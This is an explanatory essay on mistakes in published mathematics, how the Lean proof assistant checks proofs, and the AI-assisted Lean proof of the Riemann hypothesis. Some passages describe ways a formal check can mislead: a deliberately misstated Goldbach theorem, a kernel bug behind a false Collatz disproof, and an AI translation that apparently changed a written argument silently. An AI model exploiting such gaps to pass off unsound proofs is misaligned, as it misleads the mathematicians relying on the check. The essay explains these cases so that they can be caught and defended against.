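Riehl quotes Voevodsky's explanation that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. This fits what editors told Greiffenhagen about giving established authors the benefit of the doubt. Voevodsky, who had been looking into computer-assisted proof since 2003, told Nautilus that the error was "like a little present" because it strengthened his case for using computers. Scholze had a similar worry about one of his proofs. As far as he knew, every study group working through the theory had stopped before reaching that proof, and he too turned to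 formalisation.

A known error can go uncorrected for years, as happened with Daniel Biss's papers from the early 2000s. He published in the *Annals* and other leading journals, and a mistake in one proposition invalidated the main result of his *Annals* paper. Nikolai Mnev noticed the mistake, told Biss and other experts privately, and waited four years for a correction before making it public. In 2017 another journal retracted a 2002 paper by Biss because most of its results were false. Granville says such mistakes are often in definitions or the simplest arguments, which get the least scrutiny.

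Granville himself exposed an error by building on other mathematicians' work. In 2003, Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced a breakthrough on gaps between primes. Their preprint only sketched the proofs of some technical lemmas, but experts believed them because they resembled known results. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan developed the method further and found that it implied infinitely many gaps of at most 16, which was far stronger than anyone expected. They traced this to one of the lemmas and found a counterexample to it. Goldston, Yıldırım and János Pintz later found a correct version.

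Bernstein keeps a list of published theorems that were later withdrawn. In 2007 Semyon Alesker retracted one that had appeared in the *Annals* in 1999, writing, "We do not know if Theorem A is true". In 2003 Gen Nakamura and Gunther Uhlmann withdrew a theorem that *Inventiones* had published in 1994. Errors can also spread before anyone notices them, and Brent (2021), in *Some instructive mathematical errors*, describes one in a refereed journal that led at least one later author to make further mistakes.

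Published corrections probably understate the number of errors, since reporting a mistake can be unpleasant. In the 2012 essay *Conduct and Correctness in Mathematical Publishing*, a mathematician worried that readers who report mistakes were becoming outcasts. The essay draws mainly on the writer's own experience, so it cannot show how common that treatment is.

The Jacobian conjecture provides some evidence that checkers catch errors. It turned out to be false in 2026, so every earlier claimed proof must have been wrong, including those by the well-known mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, mathematicians found subtle errors in each of the claimed proofs. However, readers are more suspicious of a claimed proof of a famous open problem than of a routine lemma.

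### How common are errors?

Nobody has a good estimate of the error rate in published mathematics. To get one, experts would have to check a random sample of papers in full and separate minor slips from errors that invalidate a result. Carefully refereeing even a few hundred papers would take them an enormous amount of time. Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, note that mathematicians often believe proof leaves no room for error. That belief may also have made the question seem less urgent.

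Experienced mathematicians disagree about how reliable the literature is. Riehl calls its standards "overwhelmingly reliable", but acknowledges that it contains famous mistakes and theorems that contradict each other. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said at a seminar covered by Plus Magazine that "things are a bit out of control". He thinks people need access to the right experts to know which published results to believe.

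In the largest attempt to count errors, *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) used AI to look for them in tens of thousands of arXiv papers. The error rates it reports, from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in history and overview, are too unreliable to use. It gives the number of papers analysed as over 37,000 in one place and over 65,000 in another, while its table of results adds up to about 49,000. It puts the error rate in category theory at both 6.1% and zero. It also does not report how often a person confirmed the errors. In four of the seven papers by Leonhard Euler that the AI flagged, the AI's own attempt at the mathematics was also wrong.

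A smaller study by Browning and colleagues is more informative. They used Lean to state the main theorems, without their proofs, of 50 papers published in the *Annals* since 2020. They reviewed each statement by hand, then used AI models to look for remaining problems. In 7 of the papers, the theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption.

Nearly all of these omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem gives an upper limit for a positive quantity, and the limit includes log ℓ as a factor. When ℓ = 1, the logarithm is zero, so the limit is also zero, which is impossible for a positive quantity. The theorem left out the condition that ℓ must be at least 2. An expert would supply it without thinking, which is probably why referees did not object.

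By 2 October 2026, outside teams had submitted accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, with the missing assumptions restored. This is good evidence that the main conclusions in a top journal are usually right, but the published proofs may still have contained errors, since a formal proof can repair or replace a faulty step. The theorems also may not be typical, because Browning and colleagues began with those easiest to state in Lean, and the *Annals* gets more careful refereeing than most journals.

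In the same study, Browning and colleagues had checked their own 50 statements in depth, but the AI models still found mistakes in 11 of them. The reviewers were comparing short statements with their sources, which should be easier than checking a long proof.

Studies in neighbouring fields do not fill the gap. In *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, experts confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 errors that AI had flagged in optimisation papers. The 83% does not measure how many papers contain errors or how many errors the AI missed. *To Err Is Human* (2025) counts mistakes per paper, but in AI research, where papers include experiments and the standards of proof are different.

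### Why small errors do little damage

In standard logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable. A false theorem contradicts true ones, so anyone who used it without restriction could in principle prove anything. Mathematicians have published false theorems, but they rarely have to abandon whole subjects because of them.

In a post on the question-and-answer site MathOverflow, which theHigherGeometer (2026) reposted in October, the mathematician Mike Shulman argues that mathematics consists of ideas and understanding as well as proofs. People usually prove a theorem by finding a new idea, and that idea tends to be correct "even if the first proof given involving it is not". If the proof fails, the author can still use the idea to build another proof.

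Several of the cases fit this account. Wiles kept his overall plan while he replaced the faulty part, and Perelman's methods were enough to correct his slips. Alesker's retraction shows that an idea can also fail, or at least fall short of what its author claimed. Shulman's argument is about what usually happens, and we would need the missing error rates to say how often it does.

Bessis makes a related point about a theorem that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961. In 2002, Amnon Neeman showed that it was false. Mathematicians had relied on it for 40 years, but the damage was slight because the theorem held in the cases they cared about, which met an extra condition. Bessis thinks they avoided the false cases because they were working with meaningful concepts and had no reason to apply the theorem elsewhere.

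A reader replied to Bessis that this can be explained without any special appeal to intuition. If people widely use a false theorem in cases where it fails, they soon run into contradictions. A false theorem can therefore survive for 40 years only if people rarely use it in those cases, so little of the work built on it is wrong. Another reader pointed out that a proof with one broken step still has all its other steps. If a proof has six steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole proof has only about a 53% chance of being correct, but someone who finds a single broken step has only that one to replace. Real steps are not independent, as this reader admitted, but the example shows why repairing a proof can be much easier than finding one.

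### Proofs without a guiding idea

Shulman's explanation depends on how people find proofs. He expected mathematics to collapse if computers "mindlessly searched for theorems and proof" and sometimes made mistakes, because nobody would have an idea to fall back on when a proof failed. Bessis similarly argues that mathematics could not survive 40 years of error if its authors were machine-learning systems built to produce as many results as possible.

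The reply about contradictions also applies here. If a machine applied a false theorem widely, it would soon derive something absurd, and people would notice. This is a fair answer to the fear of total collapse. But contradictions are less likely to expose errors in results that nobody uses, and those errors still matter whenever a reader has to decide whether to trust a paper.

Text written by a language model can also be harder to referee. Human authors often become vague where they are unsure, and referees look for that. Riehl, who edits a journal, warns that a lot of the mathematical text generated by the leading AI models is "pretty good and all of it looks good". *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, makes the same observation. Models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still have a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long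 time to find.

Shulman assumes in his example that the computers search mindlessly, but current AI systems may not. Anthropic says that Claude appears to test its hypotheses on partial formal proofs while looking for new results, much as a researcher might run a numerical experiment. This is the company's description of its own product, and it does not show that Claude has ideas in Shulman's sense. Shulman also assumes that the computers make mistakes in their proofs. If a program checks every step of a formal proof, the proof's correctness no longer depends on whether anyone had a good idea. His warning applies more strongly to AI-written informal proofs, which may have no computer check and no idea that someone could use to repair them.

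## What does it establish when a computer checks a proof?

When a proof assistant accepts a proof, it establishes that one exact statement, written in the program's own language, follows from a short list of axioms. Nobody has to judge whether a plausible step holds, a judgment referees got wrong when they missed Voevodsky's false lemma. People still have to confirm that the statement is the theorem they intended, that the proof uses no unexpected axioms, and that the checking software works.

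### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft, and it is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Lean's logic is a form of type theory, which Bertrand Russell proposed in 1903 in response to a paradox about sets. Most mathematicians learn set theory instead. To reassure them, Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that shows how to translate standard set theory into this kind of type theory. A version of the type theory can also be translated into set theory, if one assumes that certain very large infinite sets exist.

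To check a theorem, someone first writes its statement in Lean. The statement uses definitions, such as those of a prime number or the zeta function, most of which come from Mathlib, a library that Lean's users maintain. According to Hales, Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code.

In most programming languages, the expression 2 + 2 = 4 becomes the value "true". In Lean, it is a statement that needs a proof. Abramov (2025) explains in *Beyond Booleans* that Lean treats the statement as a type, which is a category of values, and a proof as a value of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a value has the right type.

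People rarely write that value by hand. They use tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify this expression". Lean carries out the tactics and builds a proof object, a complete record of the deduction. It then passes the object to the kernel, a small program that checks every step. Because the kernel checks only the finished object, the check is just as reliable if a tactic contains bugs or an AI system chose the tactics by trial and error.

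Gibbons's phrase "worked when run" is a little misleading. An ordinary program can work on every input people try and still fail on the next one. Lean does run the tactics, but the proof counts because the kernel has checked the argument they produced, which can cover infinitely many cases.

The kernel checks a proof relative to its axioms, and Lean lets users add their own, including false ones. It also has a placeholder called `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it, as Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, demonstrates on the statement 2 = 2. The command `#print axioms` reveals both. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, it should list nothing beyond three standard axioms:

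- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any collection known to be non-empty.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal after a proof has grouped them together.

An entry called `sorryAx` means that the theorem, or something it depends on, is unfinished.

A user can export the proof object and check it again with an independent kernel written by other programmers, often in a different programming language. A bug in one kernel is then less likely to let a false theorem through.

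### A small example

This theorem, adapted from an example in the Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers*, is that every natural number is less than the next one.

```lean
theorem lt_next (n : Nat) : n < n + 1 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => exact Nat.zero_lt_one
  | succ i ih => exact Nat.succ_lt_succ ih

#print axioms lt_next
```

The first line names the theorem `lt_next` and introduces `n` as a natural number, which in Lean means 0, 1, 2 and so on. The statement comes after the next colon, and `:= by` begins the proof. A reader needs only this line and the definitions it uses to understand what the theorem means.

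The second line starts a proof by induction, which leaves two things to prove. The statement must hold for 0, and if it holds for some number `i`, it must also hold for `i + 1`.

The third line deals with 0, where the goal is 0 < 0 + 1. The library already has a theorem that 0 < 1, called `Nat.zero_lt_one`, and the line uses `exact` to give that theorem as the whole proof of the goal. The kernel accepts it because 0 + 1 computes to 1.

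In the fourth line, `ih` is the assumption that `i < i + 1`. The library theorem `Nat.succ_lt_succ` adds 1 to both sides of an inequality, which gives the goal, `i + 1 < i + 1 + 1`. If the proof had used `exact ih` instead, Lean would have reported an error, because `ih` proves a different inequality.

The last line makes Lean list the axioms the proof uses, and the output shows that it uses none. If the author had replaced either step with `sorry`, the file would still have compiled, with a warning, but the list would have included `sorryAx`.

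### When a correct check misleads

Lean also accepts this theorem:

```lean
theorem surprising : 2 - 3 + 3 = 3 := rfl
```

The proof, `rfl`, works when both sides compute to the same value. Lean reads these numerals as natural numbers, which cannot be negative, and its subtraction stops at zero. So 2 − 3 gives 0, and adding 3 gives 3. With integers, the same expression gives 2, as a reader would expect. The *Natural numbers* page of Lean's documentation has a similar theorem, 5 − 10 = 0.

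This is a convention, and the kernel correctly accepts the theorem. Kevin Buzzard explained in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023) that subtracting two natural numbers in Lean has to return a natural number, so the only choice is which natural number to return when the usual answer is negative. Division by zero returns 0 for a similar reason. *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* collects odd consequences of such conventions, including a theorem in Mathlib about the value of the zeta function at 1, where mathematicians normally leave it undefined.

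Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used truncated subtraction to build a fake proof of Goldbach's conjecture. The version he used says that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q. His statement required only that (p + q) − n = 0, instead of p + q = n. The primes 3 and 3 always satisfy this, because 6 − n is zero in Lean whenever n is at least 6. All six kernels he tried accepted the proof. He then tested 999,998 even numbers with ordinary arithmetic, and 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, 6.

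Karazoupis created this mismatch on purpose, in a statement short enough for anyone who knows Lean to spot it. The experiment therefore shows that such a mismatch can get past every kernel, but not how often one happens by accident.

Some misstatements are easier to catch. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so nobody will be able to prove it. An author who accidentally makes a theorem too strong is likely to find out when trying to prove it, but making it too weak may only make the proof easier.

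The same reasoning sometimes makes a successful proof good evidence that the statement is right. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement defines every group on the list, including the exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who had checked those definitions carefully. But if one were wrong, the list would probably be missing a real group and the theorem would be false. The author therefore regards Axiom's proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

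Subtler mismatches can depend on the order of a few words. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) gives an example from Hales's project on the Kepler conjecture. The theorem bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. A single constant c was meant to work for every packing, but in 2017 a reader named Scharf noticed that Hales's version lets c depend on the packing. The conjecture still follows, because c/r shrinks to zero as r grows for any one packing, but the stronger claim of one error bound for all packings does not.

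Sometimes the Lean code does not state the theorem in the accompanying paper. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 results, and the Xena Project counted about 38 in which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did. Bessis quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt on an earlier case from February 2026, when AI systems attempted ten research problems and some of their incorrect solutions also came with claims of Lean proofs.

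Even a correct formal proof of the right theorem may not confirm the written proof. An AI system that translates a paper into Lean can silently change an argument that doesn't work. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and conclude that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof still establishes it, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the written proof's method cannot rely on the check.

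Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder, in general, than any problem a computer can solve. Their result covers all possible texts, including the most awkward ones, so the statement of a particular theorem may still be easy to translate, as short statements that use well-known definitions often are.

### Can the checker be wrong?

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lothar Collatz conjectured that you always reach 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number N with 3N + 1. The disproof was wrong, even though it contained no `sorry` and both Lean's kernel and an independent one called nanoda accepted it.

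*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that when Lean's kernel processed certain complicated definitions, it dropped some of their parts without checking them. A proof could include an invalid expression there and use it to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. Nanoda did check those parts, but an older version had an unrelated bug that made it accept the invalid expression. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported Lean's. Three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

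In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He also argued that storing huge proof objects so that other programs can recheck them wastes memory, since some proof assistants protect their kernels without storing any.

The evidence since then favours independent checkers. Two days after Paulson wrote, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to search for more mistakes in Lean's kernel. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. The Collatz proof also relied on two different bugs in two programs, and one of those programs was already out of date.

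A stronger safeguard is a kernel with its own proof of correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one, con-leche, which Claude wrote and verified under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The proof shows that con-leche can never accept a contradiction, assuming that set theory itself is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the two kernels are not entirely independent. A bug could also remain in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, which has a separate compiler.

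Since version 4.35.0, released in October, Lean has had a single command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. The command also runs a version designed to stop if the computer's memory becomes corrupted. Running the check on another machine guards against a hardware fault, since two machines would have to fail in the same way.

Software bugs matter more if an author, human or AI, is trying to exploit them. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive. It recommends a tool called comparator for proofs in this category. A person writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation from the rest of the computer. It then rechecks the proof and confirms that it proves exactly the statement in the trusted file. Breitner writes in *Riemann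 con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

### How much is left to read?

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of a formal proof a person has to read. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs and put the final statements in separate files. The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, about 0.26% of the proofs' size.

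Checking the statements takes more work than their size suggests, because those files contain 218 definitions of their own. Readers can rely on the experts who have already checked Mathlib's definitions, but somebody has to compare each new definition with the usual one. For some of these results, that person must know both Lean and a specialised field of mathematics, and few people do. OpenAI's own files recorded AI agents as the reviewers.

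One of the ten was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, the claim that certain infinite groups can be recovered from algebras built from them. Its statement is 223 lines long, short enough for the right expert to read in an afternoon. Within a day of the release, a critic claimed that the groups in the counterexample failed a required condition, and four weeks later people were still arguing about it.

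Kallel and El Louadi present the dispute as a failure of human judgment that no kernel could have prevented, but their description of the file suggests a narrower problem. They report that the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already confirmed that the groups satisfy it. An expert still has to determine whether the statement's other definitions are faithful. One, for example, covers only spaces up to a certain size, and Kallel and El Louadi do not say whether this matters.

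They also argue that no machine could ever take over this job. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check that version too. This is a convincing argument that a person must make the final judgment, but machines can still help, as AI models did with the *Annals* statements that Browning and colleagues had already reviewed.

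The amount of checking varies widely across these examples. The figures for Fermat's last theorem, the classification and the Hodge conjecture come from the Xena Project, those for the August results come from Kallel and El Louadi, and the time for Mathlib comes from de Moura.

| What has to be checked | Example | How much there is |
|---|---|---|
| Statement using library definitions | Fermat's last theorem | About 2 lines, against 13 million lines of proof |
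| Statement with its own definitions | OpenAI's ten August results | 55.6 KB, against 20.6 MB of proofs |
| Statement with its own definitions | Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of essential definitions, among more than 250,000 lines that the statement's file imports |
| Statement with its own definitions | Hodge conjecture, statement only | More than 10,000 lines |
| Axioms | Any theorem | One command and up to three standard names |
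| Software | All of Mathlib, rechecked with con-leche | About 100 seconds of computing |

Reading the statement therefore usually takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to read the proof, and checking the axioms takes almost none. The difficult cases are those where Mathlib does not yet have the necessary concepts. Adding them to Mathlib, where experts review each definition once for everybody, would reduce the work of checking every later theorem that uses them.

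A mathematician who reads a prose proof also checks the theorem's statement, because it is hard to follow an argument without understanding what it is about. Kallel and El Louadi point out that a computer check removes this benefit. The statement may go unread unless someone makes a separate effort to read it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore requires an expert to confirm the statement as part of verifying any theorem that Mathlib does not already state.

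### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that a proof is a kind of dialogue between someone making a claim and a sceptic who refuses to believe it without a compelling reason. Lean automates the sceptic's role, but Friedman finds this an unsatisfying substitute because he does not consider himself to know a result is true until he has studied it and become convinced.

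In *When science communicators spread misinformation*, the blogger sunshowers (2026) makes the opposite case to Friedman's, but in reply to the astrophysicist Angela Collier. Collier had joked that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 250,000 pages long, "so you cannot check it". Sunshowers replies that anyone can download the code and check it. They need to trust that Lean's logic is sound and that at least one of several kernels applies it correctly, and check that the code states the right theorem. They do not need to understand the proof or trust the person who published it.

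People repeated the check for the Riemann files. Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted his own results on the day of the announcement, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of others had compiled the code by the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Not everyone has a computer that can check the largest proofs. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The check then succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, but Anthropic, the company making the claim, had lent the author that machine.

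The reply still answers much of Friedman's objection. People who rely on authority usually have to take someone's word for a result, whereas a Lean proof comes with the means to test it. They must still trust the people who wrote the kernels and reviewed the definitions, and *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) lists an endless regress of this kind among three objections to automated proof. But mathematicians who use a published theorem already trust its author and referee. With Lean, they trust a few public programs that many people have tried to break.

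Friedman's argument about personal conviction is stronger. Repeating a computer check can make someone more confident that a theorem is true, but it gives them no more insight into why it is true.

### The sphere-packing project

For most of Lean's history, people translated proofs into it by hand. AI took over much of this work in 2026. A project on packing spheres was an early sign of the change. In 2016, Maryna Viazovska found the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight-dimensional space, which won her a Fields Medal in 2022. She and several collaborators then solved the problem in 24 dimensions.

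In 2023, Viazovska met Sidharth Hariharan, then a master's student working with Lean, and they decided to write formal versions of both proofs. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* describes their plan. They and their colleagues divided the eight-dimensional proof into many small tasks and listed them on a public website, launched in June 2025. Anyone in the Lean community could reserve a task, and the team had set aside one part for an undergraduate's thesis.

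A new company called Math, Inc. contacted them that autumn. It had used its AI system, Gauss, to complete some smaller parts of the project, and shared some of the results. Then, Hariharan recalls, "the communication stopped". The company says it was too small to improve its system and work on his project at the same time. When it later tested Gauss on the eight-dimensional proof, the system produced the whole proof. In March 2026, about a week after announcing that result, Math, Inc. announced a formal proof for 24 dimensions.

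How much of this Gauss did alone depends on the proof. Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, writes in Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* that people had to set out the plan, shape its structure and make sure the right concepts were in place. For eight dimensions, Gauss then did in days what the contributors had expected to take months. Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. says the company gave Gauss only the published paper for 24 dimensions.

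Poiroux put the 24-dimensional proof at around 120,000 lines of Lean. Hales says the project generated about 500,000 lines, which later pruning reduced to about 200,000. Even the pruned version is equal in length to 8% of Mathlib. Such length makes the proof hard to keep usable, because a new version of Lean comes out every month and old code often stops working.

Hariharan's team objected to how Math, Inc. had behaved but did not dispute that the proof was correct. They had put two years of work into the project and did not know that the company was close to finishing it. The tasks they had planned for volunteers and a student were suddenly done. Poiroux accepted that the company's silence could have looked deliberate and said it would be more careful. The company now works with Hariharan and other experts to translate more of mathematics.

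Larger translations soon followed. In September Anthropic announced that Claude had written its proof of Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, a tiny fraction of the time Hales's project on the Kepler conjecture took. De Moura knows of a Lean project with more than 50 million lines and of proposals for libraries of more than a billion lines. He warns that the current method of rechecking proofs with independent kernels does not scale to developments of this size. Lean's developers are working on ways to check such developments piece by piece.

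## What happened when an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released?

On Friday 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code with a short note. Unlike Claude's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, which followed an argument that mathematicians had published and checked decades earlier, this proof had no published original. Alessandro Masullo's manuscript appeared a few hours later, with hundreds of pages of prose and no formal proof.

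### The note and the code

Alpöge posted the note on his own website. Yates (2026) reports in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that it is four pages long and opens with his belief that he has "discovered a proof". The accompanying archive had 14 parts and contained nearly 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to IANS (2026). Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. This one, however, came from an established number theorist, in a form that a computer could check.

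The work took less than six weeks, according to the Chinese news report *AI六周，人类十二年* (大皖新闻, 2026). MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of his own role. He started with an easier setting and steered the work towards another in which a pair of ideas could perhaps be combined. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes him writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta's reporter still thinks the result needed Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent AI results.

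Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary prose, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages, and he held it back as an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The note sketches the argument, but experts could not make sense of the sketch. One told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take the claim seriously.

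The November proof came out without the kind of explanation Anthropic had given for an earlier result. In August, Claude failed to settle the hypothesis but found new results about the zeta function. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined that work to understand it and see how it related to earlier research, while another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version.

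### What the code proves

The main theorem uses a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, which Sutherland reproduces with his verification files. The definition states the conjecture as Riemann did, but explicitly excludes the point s = 1. Lean's conventions give the zeta function a value there, and excluding the point stops that value from affecting the theorem.

The code proves four more theorems, including one that the relevant zeros of all Dirichlet L-functions lie on the same line as those of the zeta function. Dirichlet L-functions resemble the zeta function, except that each term of the sum has a coefficient and the coefficients repeat in a fixed pattern. For example, the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives the sum 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …. The zeros of this function determine how evenly the primes split between those that leave remainder 1 and those that leave remainder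 3 when divided by 4.

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis and one version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis (GRH). Many accounts call the result a proof of GRH, but mathematicians also use that name for claims about larger families of functions. Masullo's manuscript covers a somewhat wider range than the Lean proof, according to 大皖新闻.

### Rechecking the files

Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement, and Lean's kernel had rechecked every file by about 18:17. Sutherland also confirmed that the five theorems depended only on the three standard axioms and that the copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte. Without that comparison, someone could have altered a Mathlib definition and passed off an easier theorem as the Riemann hypothesis.

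He then exported the complete proof, about 62 gigabytes, and gave it to other kernels. Nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three. Con-leche also compared the five theorems with a separate file containing only the intended statements, and they matched. Another checker, lean4lean, stopped on five of the files because it reached a preset limit, then accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

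Two checkers supplied with the latest version of Lean (an older version of con-leche and a related program called con-ron) could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition that the code uses. They therefore neither accepted nor rejected it. The newer version of con-leche did support that kind of definition.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo did the same, as he records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Although Anthropic's software was helping to check Anthropic's proof, the results came from the checking programs, and anyone can repeat the runs without Claude because both mathematicians published what they had done. Rubinstein started afresh from Alpöge's archive and searched the source code for unproved assumptions. By 21 November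 he had the same result as Sutherland.

That day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), they applied four tests that Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November. The formal statement must be the right one, and the code must compile, prove that statement, and not exploit a bug in the kernel. Lean's official kernel was still checking the exported file when Sutherland updated his page on Friday night, but it had accepted the proof by the time of the joint statement. The export contains no commands that a computer could run, so malicious code hidden in the source could not have interfered with these checks.

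The communities' certificate names only the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland and Rubinstein checked all five theorems. Rubinstein also explains why the formal statement about Dirichlet L-functions means what it should.

Public doubts continued anyway. Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, describes a widely shared attempt to "debunk" the proof. Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on a political blog, refers to critics who found vacuous definitions in the middle of the code. A definition that requires less than its name suggests could easily mislead someone reading the argument. But it could not make a false theorem pass, because the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and the kernel checks every step leading to it.

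### Explaining the proof

Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that experts usually need months to check a major proof. Checking this one took about a day, but the explanation still had to come afterwards. Four days after the release, Buzzard told The Register, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

Alpöge announced two other AI-assisted results with collaborators on the same day, both about the equations of fluid motion. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the Riemann proof as the one mathematicians had digested least. On a first look, it appeared to use the full power of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of work connecting number theory with the study of symmetry. Tao expected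 digestion to take some time but thought it would help that mathematicians could ask a human author questions.

Rubinstein began writing a guide at once, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It had 164 pages on 21 November and 265 a day later. The guide covers only the zeta function and derives the Riemann hypothesis from three ingredients. Two are estimates that it proves from published theorems. The third, an upper limit for a certain sum over powers of primes, contains most of the difficulty. The guide reduces that limit to thirteen statements in classical language and proves none of them outright. Readers can therefore see how the argument ends but still have to rely on the Lean code for its core.

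On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a far shorter Lean proof of all five theorems, again made with Claude. One edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and another, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition, and by the next day six kernels had accepted it. Most of the original 17 million lines were evidently unnecessary, so the line count is a poor measure of how much there is to understand. But a short formal proof can still be hard to follow if nobody has explained the ideas.

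Number theorists soon began presenting the proof to their colleagues. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. When Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) appeared on 25 November, the proof still had no definitive written account, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not recognised it. Under Clay's rules, recognition would take at least two years even if a journal published the proof immediately.

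### Masullo's manuscript

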